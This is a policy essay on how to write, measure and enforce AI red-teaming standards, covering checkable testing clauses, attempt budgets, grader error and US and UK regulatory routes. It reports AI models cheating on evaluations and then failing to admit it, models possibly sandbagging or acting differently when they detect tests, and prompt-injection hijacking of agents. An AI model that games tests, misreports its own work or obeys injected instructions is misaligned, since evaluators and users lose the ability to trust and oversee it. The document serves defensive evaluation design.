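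The United Kingdom acted on this kind of evidence first, when its government security advisers recommended against routine password changes in 2015. NIST followed in 2017 with SP 800-63B, which said that organisations "should not" impose composition rules or regular changes. In July 2025, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) strengthened this to "shall not", although an organisation must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. The minimum length for passwords used on their own also rose from eight characters to 15, according to a comparison by Rolling Thunder Security. An organisation can therefore now fail an assessment for imposing a rule that NIST favoured in its 2004 estimates.

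NIST took seven years to respond to the 2010 studies, and others took longer. The payment card industry's security standard kept requiring password changes every 90 days for years after 2017. Such rules last because they are easy to check and nobody gets into trouble for following them. A requirement that every red team try 10,000 prompts could last for the same reasons. An auditor could confirm the number in minutes, and a developer could reach it with 10,000 versions of an attack that its model already resists.

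### Five questions for a proposed practice

These histories suggest five questions that a committee should ask before it adopts a red-teaming practice.

1. What evidence shows that the practice works? The committee should look for results from real tests, preferably compared with doing something else. Burr and his colleagues had a plausible calculation but no such results.
2. Has anyone independent tried to defeat it? For a testing practice, this means trying to build a system that passes the test and is still unsafe.
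3. Who proposed the practice, and what do they gain from it? An interested expert may still be right, but someone without the same interest should check the work.
4. Has the committee published its reasons? These should include the alternatives it considered and its answers to serious objections, as NIST's AES reports did.
5. How will the committee withdraw the practice? It should set a review date and say in advance what evidence would change its mind. NIST planned to review AES every five years, which is too slow for AI.

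The committee shouldn't add the answers up into a score, for the reasons NIST's AES team gave. Some failures matter more than others. If a sponsor refuses to explain part of a method, as the NSA did with *Q*, the committee should leave the method out, however good it otherwise looks. If a practice is only short of evidence, the committee can recommend it with an early review date and make it a requirement later if the evidence improves.

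### Should rival developers test each other's models?

A standard could require every developer of a powerful model to have a competitor red-team it. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse attempts.

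The exercise produced useful findings, which is some evidence for the practice. But it was a single exchange between two companies, and nobody gave the same models to a specialist testing firm for comparison. A committee couldn't tell whether a competitor finds more problems than another outsider would, or finds them at a lower cost.

Independent researchers could test the practice by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many each kind of tester finds. A similar design worked for Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. Until someone runs a trial like this with rival developers, the proposal doesn't satisfy the second question.

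The companies' conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Few people know as much about attacking a frontier model as the staff of another frontier developer, which is a good reason to use them as testers. But a developer may gain customers by making a competitor look unsafe, or may go easy on the competitor in the hope of the same treatment. Anthropic has published a result in which a competitor's model did better than its own, which is mildly reassuring. A standard could require both companies to disclose their commercial ties and what each had at stake, and to let an independent tester repeat a sample of the attacks.

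In its published reasons, the committee would also have to answer an obvious objection from small companies. The firm that sells the hospital its booking assistant has no frontier laboratory to test the product, and might not want a direct competitor to see how it works.

On the present evidence, the committee should allow but not require developers to use competitors as outside testers, and any developer that does so should have to disclose the relationship. The committee could review the rule after a year and drop it if trials with planted flaws showed that specialist firms did just as well without the conflict of interest.

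### Where a model differs from a cipher

NIST could publish every detail of an AES candidate because a good cipher stays secure when the attacker knows everything except the key. By contrast, the developer of an unreleased AI model usually keeps the model's weights secret to protect its investment and prevent misuse, and some of the model's safeguards work less well once attackers know how they operate. Outsiders can attack such a model only if the developer gives them access, and the developer decides how much they see.

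It is also easier to agree that someone has broken a cipher than that a red-team attack has succeeded. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and check that it recovers a key. Reviewers of a red-team report may disagree about whether an answer was dangerous, and the developer may have changed the model before the reviewers can repeat the attack. Some results in cryptography are also hard to check. Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the improved attack on reduced AES, because the attack is too large for anyone to run.

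Publishing an attack on a cipher is safe while the cipher is only a candidate, but it can hurt people once they depend on the cipher. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies told the government but are withholding their methods while organisations move to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Publishing a working jailbreak for a popular model poses the same problem, though the developer can often block it within days.

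Secrecy could also bring back the problem NIST had with Dual_EC_DRBG. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. It also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. This description seems unfair to NIST's own testing centre, which also tests unreleased models. But if it is even partly right, NIST will again depend on the NSA for expertise it can't easily check.

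During the AES competition, NIST's staff worried that the NSA might tell them about a classified weakness in one of the ciphers. NIST would then have had to reject the cipher without saying why. Smid writes that the two agencies discussed this without finding a good solution, and that it never happened. It is much more likely to happen with red teaming, because some of the most serious tests concern weapons and cyberattacks. NIST could at least state which requirements rest on classified evidence, have experts from outside the NSA review them, and give each one an early expiry date. The SKIPJACK panel persuaded few people, so NIST should keep such requirements to a minimum.

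Most of a red-teaming standard doesn't need this secrecy, because NIST would be standardising a testing method and not the model. It can publish the method and invite people to defeat it using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would bring much of the AES process to red teaming, including published criteria and attacks that outsiders can repeat. The results might not hold for stronger models, as the Gray Swan competition showed, so NIST would also need confidential trials on a few frontier models. It could publish how many planted flaws the testers found without revealing how they found them.

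## Writing requirements that can be checked

A committee has to describe each practice it chooses precisely enough for an independent assessor to tell whether a company followed it. Many developers recommend using outside testers and giving them enough time. A company that hired one consultant for a day could claim to have done this, and an assessor would have no grounds to disagree.

Changing "should" to "shall" makes the advice a requirement but doesn't make it checkable. Nobody can check "the provider shall allow sufficient time", because the committee hasn't decided how much time is sufficient.

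### What the Japanese and OWASP guides leave open

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, is among the most detailed government texts on the subject. It divides an exercise into 15 steps. In steps 1 to 5, managers approve the exercise, find money and testers, and agree on a plan, a test environment and whom to alert if something breaks. In steps 6 to 10, the team works out what could go wrong, attacks the system, keeps records and asks for any defences relaxed for the exercise to be restored. Steps 11 to 15 cover analysis, reports, repairs and follow-up.

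Step 8, the attack itself, has three stages. Testers first try known tricks on the model one prompt at a time. They then adapt the tricks that worked to the system being tested, and finally attack the whole system. With the hospital's booking assistant, they might find that role-play gets past the model's refusals, write the role-play into a referral letter, and see whether a patient's record leaves the hospital.

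The guide is much less definite about outside testers. A company without its own testing staff "can" engage a third party, and it is "advisable" to allow sufficient time. The person who plans the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for the system, but a colleague from another department could qualify.

The choice of "shall" or "should" is also a poor guide to what matters. In step 5 the team "shall" confirm whom to contact if a test has unexpected effects, but most of the advice on planning attacks uses "should". The English text is a translation and refers readers to the original for accuracy, so the difference may not be deliberate. A standard used in several countries needs an agreed equivalent of "shall" in each language.

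Japan AISI's guide can still be useful. The institute published the first version in September 2024 and revised it six months later, after red-teaming a real system that looked up documents to answer questions. The revision added sample documents from that exercise, which a new team would probably find more useful than a list of requirements.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, divides testing into four layers: the model, its implementation, the wider system and its behaviour at runtime. For the booking assistant, these would roughly be the language model, the vendor's instructions and filters, the connections to hospital records, and what happens when patients and staff use it. A committee could make this a checkable rule by requiring a company to list its attacks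 on each layer and explain why it left any layer untested.

### From advice to a clause

To turn "use outside testers with enough time" into a requirement, the committee has to decide who must act, when, at what level and with what proof.

The duty should fall on the provider, meaning the company that releases the system. For the booking assistant, the provider is the vendor, even if another company trained the model. "Outside" also needs a definition, since a former employee or a tester who gets a bonus for favorable results may not be independent.

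Timing is harder to specify because AI products change often. Japan AISI advises a first exercise before release and further ones when, for example, a developer updates the model or changes its standing instructions. Some vendors change those instructions every week, so requiring a full test each time would be excessive. It is more reasonable to require one when a product gets a new model or access to new data or tools.

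For the level, the committee has to pick a number without much evidence. Anthropic once estimated that experts need more than 100 hours with a model to assess national-security risks, and 120 hours would be a plausible starting point for an ordinary product that handles sensitive records. At the roughly $100 an hour that OpenAI paid its GPT-4 testers, that would cost $12,000. The clause might then read:

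1. Before it first releases a system, the provider shall engage at least two outside testers to attack it.
2. An outside tester shall not have worked for the provider in the previous 12 months, except as a tester, and shall receive the same fee whatever the result.
3. Between them, the testers shall spend at least 120 hours attacking the version the provider intends to release, with its normal safeguards on.
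4. If the provider fixes a flaw, the testers shall repeat the successful attack on the fixed version.
5. The provider shall repeat the whole test before releasing a version that uses a different model or has access to new kinds of data or tools.
6. The provider shall keep, for three years, the contracts, the time sheets, a log of every attempt and each tester's signed statement of what they had no time to try.
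7. The provider should choose at least one tester who knows the field in which people will use the system.

An assessor could check the first six points in a day or two by adding up the hours, comparing the version in the log with the one on sale, and calling a tester. The seventh is a "should" because a small company may not find a suitable specialist, but it would have to be a "shall" in a profile for biological weapons.

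The signed statement gives the assessor some evidence of whether 120 hours was enough. If testers keep writing that they ran out of time before reaching the patient records, the committee will know it set the number too low.

The clause still can't guarantee skill. Two people could spend 120 hours pasting in prompts they found online. In the Gray Swan competition, a single participant wrote the most widely successful family of attacks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers can't tell whether a vendor can test a real system or only run a packaged set of jailbreaks. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* gives buyers warning signs to look for and questions to ask about the vendor's threat models and the rigour of its evaluations. An assessor could use similar questions when reading the log.

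### Prescribing a process or a result

The clause above prescribes a process. A committee could instead prescribe a result, such as "no tester shall obtain another patient's record within 120 hours", and let the company decide how to achieve it.

Result requirements are attractive because they concern what the hospital cares about and leave room for better methods, whereas a process requirement can become outdated, as the old password rules did. But a company that must pass a test has a reason to choose weak testers, so a result requirement works only if somebody else controls the test. People must also agree on what counts as failure, which is easier for a stolen record than for a dangerous answer.

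NIST has so far preferred flexible processes. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own objectives. This suits a hospital deciding what to measure, but two vendors could both follow the method and produce results that cannot be compared.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead sets conditions for the evidence. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of ten governments' AI testing bodies, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that a test result also holds in real conditions. These are the right qualities to require, but each, like "enough time", has to be spelled out before an assessor can check it.

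For most red teaming, requiring a process and a report is the better choice. Once an independent body can run the tests, the committee could also require systems to pass tests for a few clear failures, such as leaking records.

### Why a success rate needs an attempt budget

Any result requirement and any honest report must account for the number of attempts. If each independent attempt on the booking assistant has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

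| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at a 1% rate | At a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

A vendor that reports a 1% attack success rate tells the hospital little unless it also reports how many attempts an attacker could make. A 1% rate may be tolerable if the assistant locks an account after three suspicious messages, but it probably isn't if anyone can open new accounts for free.

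Every attempt in a test can also fail by chance, even when the true success rate is above zero. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit.

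At that upper limit, an attacker who also had 300 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The true rate may well be lower, but the test can't rule out one that high. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 17,500 attempts without a success, 58 times as many as the attacker has. Only automated tools could make that many. The committee should not let a vendor describe a few hundred failed attempts as proof of security.

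### Attackers who adapt

The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers adapt. They read each refusal, change the wording, drop ideas that fail and copy ones that have worked for other people, so their fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than their first.

Testers can break the assumption in the other direction by repeating attacks. If a team tries ten attacks 30 times each, it has made 300 attempts but tested only ten different attacks. If all ten fail every time, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar attacks that would work is about 26%, compared with the 1% that the formula gives for 300 independent attempts.

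Both effects appear in the results of *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST's testing centre published in January 2025. The centre's staff tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. They used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, messaging on Slack and banking. In each scenario, they used a prompt injection to try to divert the agent from a legitimate task.

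The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with red teamers from the UK institute to develop attacks for this particular model, using some of the office tasks and holding others back for testing. On the held-back tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A company that had used only the existing attacks could have reported 11% in good faith. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the system.

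The centre also tried repeating attacks. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% with 25 attempts per attack. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have succeeded almost every time. That assumption overestimated the gain from repetition, probably because some attacks nearly always failed however often the staff tried them. Testing a fixed set of attacks, on the other hand, underestimated what an attacker gains from adapting.

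The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. NIST points out that a single average hides these differences. Downloading and running a malicious program, for example, was both easy to trigger and very damaging. A standard should therefore require testers to report a separate rate for each kind of harm.

These figures describe an old model, and newer ones resist such attacks better. The comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks is still useful and suggests another requirement: testers shall spend part of their time developing attacks for the specific system they are testing, and shall report the results of those attacks separately.

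### NIST's two documents on measurement

Two of NIST's 2026 documents are relevant to these numbers. The draft of AI 800-2 gives practices for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. NIST announced it on 30 January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March, and had not released a final version by early December. The NAAIMES guide, which builds on the draft, explicitly excludes red-team testing, even when automated. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

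NIST has finished AI 800-3, its report on statistics, titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to the report, evaluators often confuse benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, with generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the much larger set of questions like them. Generalised accuracy is less certain because a different selection of questions might have given a different score, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the larger one.

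A vendor that tries 200 attacks knows how often those 200 work, but its hospital customer wants to know how often untried attacks would work. A report should state whether its figure describes the attacks tried or estimates the success rate of untried ones, and give the margin of error for that figure.

NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty separately from each AI model's ability. Evaluators can then separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's trial on 22 language models, two groups of tasks had nearly the same average score, about 83%. In one group, models performed fairly consistently on repeated attempts at the same question, but did much better on some questions than on others. In the other group, models were less consistent on the same question, but their performance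 varied less between questions.

An average success rate of 1% could mean that one attack in 100 always works, or that each of the 100 works 1% of the time. The difference is important for security. In the first case, the developer may be able to block the one attack, but an attacker who finds it before then can succeed every time.

The main difficulty, which better statistics can't remove, is that generalised accuracy assumes the test questions resemble a sample of the larger set, while an attacker deliberately looks for exceptions. The committee should require these methods for fixed sets of attacks and avoid applying their margins of error to what a determined person might find.

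### Keeping the test secret

A developer that has the test questions can train its model to pass them, sometimes by accident when copies end up in the training data. NIST addresses this in its new testbed, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), by keeping the test data private. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July, outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

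AITE is still small. It opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the tests' subjects as quantum dots, genomics and video events, so none of them covers security. NIST also warns that a model's results on these tasks may differ from its results on new ones.

NIST could use the same arrangement to keep a secret collection of attacks. A vendor would submit its assistant, and NIST would report how many attacks worked without revealing them. This would stop vendors from choosing their own tests and make a result requirement much more practical. NIST would have to limit submissions, because a vendor that could try again every day would gradually learn the attacks. It would also have to replace attacks as they leaked or went out of date.

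Even a secret collection is fixed, so it would have missed the jump from 11% to 81% in the hijacking tests. It makes sense as a minimum that every system must pass, with human testers free to go further.

### Checking the grader

Large tests depend on automated grading. Japan AISI warns that automated attack tools wrongly count many attacks as successful, and advises experts to check these results by hand.

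When few attempts succeed, even a grader with a low error rate can report more false successes than real ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It will report 298 successes, and the vendor will announce a success rate of about 3% when the true rate is 1%. A grader that misses successes is more dangerous, because it makes an unsafe system look safe.

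NAAIMES recommends comparing an automated grader with human judgments on a representative sample. For red teaming, a random sample would be inefficient, since 100 answers from this test would contain about one real success. A better rule would require people to check all or a large share of the flagged answers, and a random sample of the rest.

People make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* describes a quick test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which peralice (2026) at first mistook some of the grader's accusations of cheating for bugs. On closer inspection, the grader was right, and the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. So two people should judge the disputed cases separately, and the report should state how often they disagreed.

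Testers also can't rely on a model's account of its own behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the test software. When asked, they both identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute now combines manual review with a monitoring program. A standard should require a log of everything an agent did during a test, since its final answer may leave out important actions.

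### Models that suspect a test

A test is meant to predict what a system will do in use, which is harder if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern, in its 2026 risk report, that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe and might then deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

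The evidence on how models behave when they suspect they are being tested is mixed. peralice added one line to the start of a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a gap as large as Fable 5.2's would make a test result nearly useless for predicting how a model behaves outside tests.

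OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10 to 37 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% in real use.

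The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a malicious instruction that they should resist. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and all six models came from one company.

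To account for test awareness, a committee can require developers to report how often a model mentioned a test, separate the results for those runs, and compare a sample of test results with similar cases from real use. It can't correct for test awareness by adjusting every score in the same direction, because the direction isn't known. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers would therefore have to repeat the comparison with real use for each new model.

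Counting mentions works only while models write down what they suspect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A low count should therefore carry less weight than a close match with real use.

The problem is less serious for some kinds of red teaming. A request for weapon instructions looks much the same from a tester as from a criminal, so a model that grows suspicious of one will probably grow suspicious of the other. An agent can more easily tell a fake hospital with invented patients from a real one. Developers should therefore put most of their work on realism into tests of agents.

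### A reporting template

All of these requirements depend on a report that an assessor can compare with the logs. Japan AISI recommends that the report include the starting conditions, the routes of attack, examples of successful attacks, the reasons for judging them successful and whether the system's operator noticed. It also recommends including high-risk scenarios even if the team decided not to try them. CSET explains that the choice of attacker and tools limits what a team can find. For example, lockpicks help test a bank's doors but not whether its staff would fall for a trick. The template therefore includes both the attacker and the tools.

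This example again uses the hospital's booking assistant, with invented details. A company could publish everything in it except the wording of attacks that might still work.

| Field | What the provider shall state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The version tested, the version released, and the safeguards that were on | Tested 2.1 with all filters on; released 2.2, which differs only in the fix below |
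| Testers | Their employer, relevant experience, ties to the provider, and hours | Three people from a security firm, one a former hospital pharmacist; fixed fee; 150 hours |
| Harms and attackers | Which harms the team looked for, and who might cause them | Leaked records, caused by a dishonest patient; dangerous medical advice, given to an honest one |
| Access and tools | What the team knew and could use | A patient login, the ability to send referral letters, and an automated prompt tool |
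| Attempt budget | The number of different attacks, repeats of each, and attacks made for this system | 60 attacks, each tried 20 times; 25 written for this assistant |
| Results for each harm | Successes, attempts and margin of error | Records: 1 of 40 attacks worked, in 3 of its 20 attempts (15%; 95% interval 3% to 38%). Advice: none of 20 attacks worked (95% upper limit 14% of similar attacks) |
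| Grading | Who or what judged success, and how people checked it | A program flagged 11 answers. Two people checked those and 200 others, and agreed on 3 successes |
| Test awareness | How often the model mentioned a test, and how its behaviour compared with real use | Mentioned in 18% of attempts; no comparison yet, because the product is new |
| Detection | Whether the operator's monitoring noticed successful attacks | No alarm for any of the three |
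| Fixes | What the provider changed, and the result of repeating the attack | Restricted access to records; the attack then failed in 300 attempts (95% upper limit 1%) |
| Gaps | What the team left out or had no time to try | Training data, languages other than English, and attacks through email attachments |
| Decision | Who approved the release, and which known flaws remained | The chief executive; monitoring still does not detect this kind of attack |

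## Giving the standard force: guidance, procurement, directives and law

A reporting template protects the hospital only if vendors have a reason to fill it in. NIST can't make private companies follow the standards it publishes. Requiring compliance takes a contract, an order or a law, and the quicker options tend to cover fewer organisations.

| Route | Legal basis in the United States | Time needed | Main weakness |
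|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | NIST's role as a technical adviser | Months | Companies can ignore it. |
| Consensus standard used by an agency | National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995; OMB Circular A-119 | Years to write, then more time to adopt | A regulation usually fixes one edition. |
| Purchasing rule | OMB's authority over agencies, and each contract | Six months to a year | It covers only what the government buys. |
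| CISA directive | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 | Months | It binds only civilian federal agencies. |
| Statute | A vote of Congress or a state legislature | Usually years | Mistakes are slow to correct. |

OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage themselves.

### Guidance and consensus standards

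Agencies can issue guidance quickly. NIST, the NSA and CISA took five months to get from a workshop to their October practices on escaped agents. Guidance can also gain some force without a new law. If a vendor falsely tells customers that it follows NIST's advice on red teaming, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against it for deception. A vendor that makes no such claim avoids that risk, so this works only where buyers insist on the claim.

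Consensus standards have firmer legal backing. The 1995 act requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. Circular A-119, which OMB last revised in 2016, explains how to do this, and an agency that writes its own standard must report its reasons. If ISO/IEC finishes Part 7, an American agency that wants red-teaming rules will have to consider it first. But the circular doesn't require an agency to make rules, and Part 7 will probably contain few requirements to enforce.

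An agency that puts a standard into a regulation must name a particular edition, and it needs a new rulemaking to adopt the next one. That could leave companies testing with attacks that stopped working years ago. The Food and Drug Administration has a better arrangement for medical devices: it keeps a list of recognised standards that manufacturers can use to support their applications, and it updates the list by publishing a notice.

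### Purchasing rules

OMB can tell agencies what to demand from the companies that sell to them. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing. M-25-21 gave agencies a year to start testing "high-impact" AI before using it, assessing its effects and monitoring it afterwards. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

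Suppose a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to buy the booking assistant. OMB defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. The hospital could reasonably decide that booking appointments falls outside this definition, even though the assistant can open patient records. If it decided the assistant was high-impact, it would have to test it, but OMB set no minimum number of hours or attempts. A NIST standard could set those minimums, and OMB could require it in a page or two.

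Purchasing rules can affect private buyers too, because a vendor that has fixed a flaw for one hospital will probably sell the fixed version to the rest. But a later memorandum can cancel these rules. In March 2024, OMB encouraged agencies to ask sellers of generative AI for red-team results, but the April 2025 memoranda replaced that policy. Similarly, in September 2022, OMB told agencies to use only software whose makers attested that they followed NIST's secure development practices. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide for itself.

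### From a hackers' custom to a binding directive

CISA's directives have been more durable, and the best precedent for red teaming is the one on vulnerability disclosure. In the 1990s, people who found a flaw in someone else's software had no agreed way to report it, and some companies responded to reports with legal threats. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a short policy that gave vendors five working days to reply before he disclosed a flaw publicly. Two other researchers proposed a fuller version to the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2002, but withdrew it after members objected that it was outside the group's scope.

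ISO/IEC published its vulnerability disclosure standard, 29147, in 2014. It explains how a vendor should receive reports and tell users about fixes. The first edition contained only guidelines, and the 2018 edition added requirements. By then companies and the Defense Department had run disclosure programmes for years, but CISA found that most civilian agencies still had no formal way to receive a report.

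In November 2019, CISA invited the public to comment on a draft directive for the first time. It issued the final version, BOD 20-01, on 2 September 2020. Each agency had 180 days to publish a policy stating which systems people could test, how to report a flaw, and that the agency would not pursue legal action against anyone who tested in good faith. The policy had to cover at least one internet-accessible system at first and all of them within two years. By the end of 2022, researchers had reported more than 1,300 valid flaws through a platform CISA shares with agencies, and the agencies had fixed about 1,100.

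The process took 20 years, six of them after the ISO/IEC standard came out. CISA's main contribution was to turn a few parts of an established practice into duties with deadlines. Anyone can check whether an agency has met the first duty by looking for the policy on its website. A directive on red teaming could begin the same way, by covering one AI agent per agency and setting a date for covering the rest.

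Red teaming would be harder to require than a disclosure policy. Publishing a policy costs little, while 120 hours of outside testing would cost about $12,000 per product. CISA also has power only to protect federal information and systems, so it could order agencies to test whether an assistant leaks records, but probably not whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

### A British code becomes a European standard

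The United Kingdom has taken a quicker route. In January 2025, after consulting on a draft the previous year, its government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, with 13 principles. The government had always intended to offer the text to ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published a version that spring as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which needed approval only from ETSI's own members. In January 2026 ETSI announced a European standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies had also approved and must now adopt as a national standard.

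ETSI's process took about a year, while ISO/IEC has spent longer on Part 7 without reaching a final draft. ETSI had the advantage of starting with a complete text that people had already criticised. NIST's zero draft on testing could bring a similar benefit.

The quick process produced less detailed requirements. Under the British code, developers "shall" test the security of every model and system they release, but they only "should" use independent testers. The booking assistant's vendor could satisfy the testing provision by having its own staff test for an afternoon. EN 304 223 is also voluntary. ETSI didn't write it in response to the Commission's request for AI Act standards, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

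Britain has shown how a text like this can become law. In October 2018 it published a code for internet-connected consumer products, also with 13 guidelines, and ETSI turned it into a European standard by 2020. A 2022 act let ministers make three of the guidelines compulsory from April 2024. Manufacturers may no longer use a universal default password, must give people a way to report flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. The government chose duties that were easy to check and left the other ten guidelines voluntary, and it would be sensible to start the same way with red teaming.

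### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no comparable path from a public code to a law. It does have a scheme for examining powerful models before release, but only a small group has read the details. President Trump created the scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, he did so because new models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

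Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to set up two things. The first is a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The second is a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model is covered
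- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The Record reports that an earlier version of the order had a 90-day review and that industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days.

The benchmark measures what a model can do, which is different from red-teaming its safeguards. Government testers could use the 30 days for red teaming, but the order doesn't require it or specify any method. A public red-teaming standard would help because developers would know in advance what the testers planned to try.

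Under section 3(c) of President Trump's order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because it restricts only what officials may do under section 3, not their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and a president can revoke it at any time.

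The government used one of those other powers ten days later. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch the model broadly.

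The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view, describing an involuntary system of approval before release. These events show that the government can delay a launch and that a developer would be unwise to ignore a request. But they all happened before officials had finished the framework, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework formalised this practice or restrained it.

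### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Leading AI companies discussed it at the White House the next day. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

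Her account, based partly on other reports and an unnamed source, is among the fullest available. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national-security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and the developer's own employees may have limited access. Open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most, appear to be outside the framework.

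Since then, people have repeatedly asked for the text. More than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials had previewed the framework with selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October how far industry had influenced it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers.

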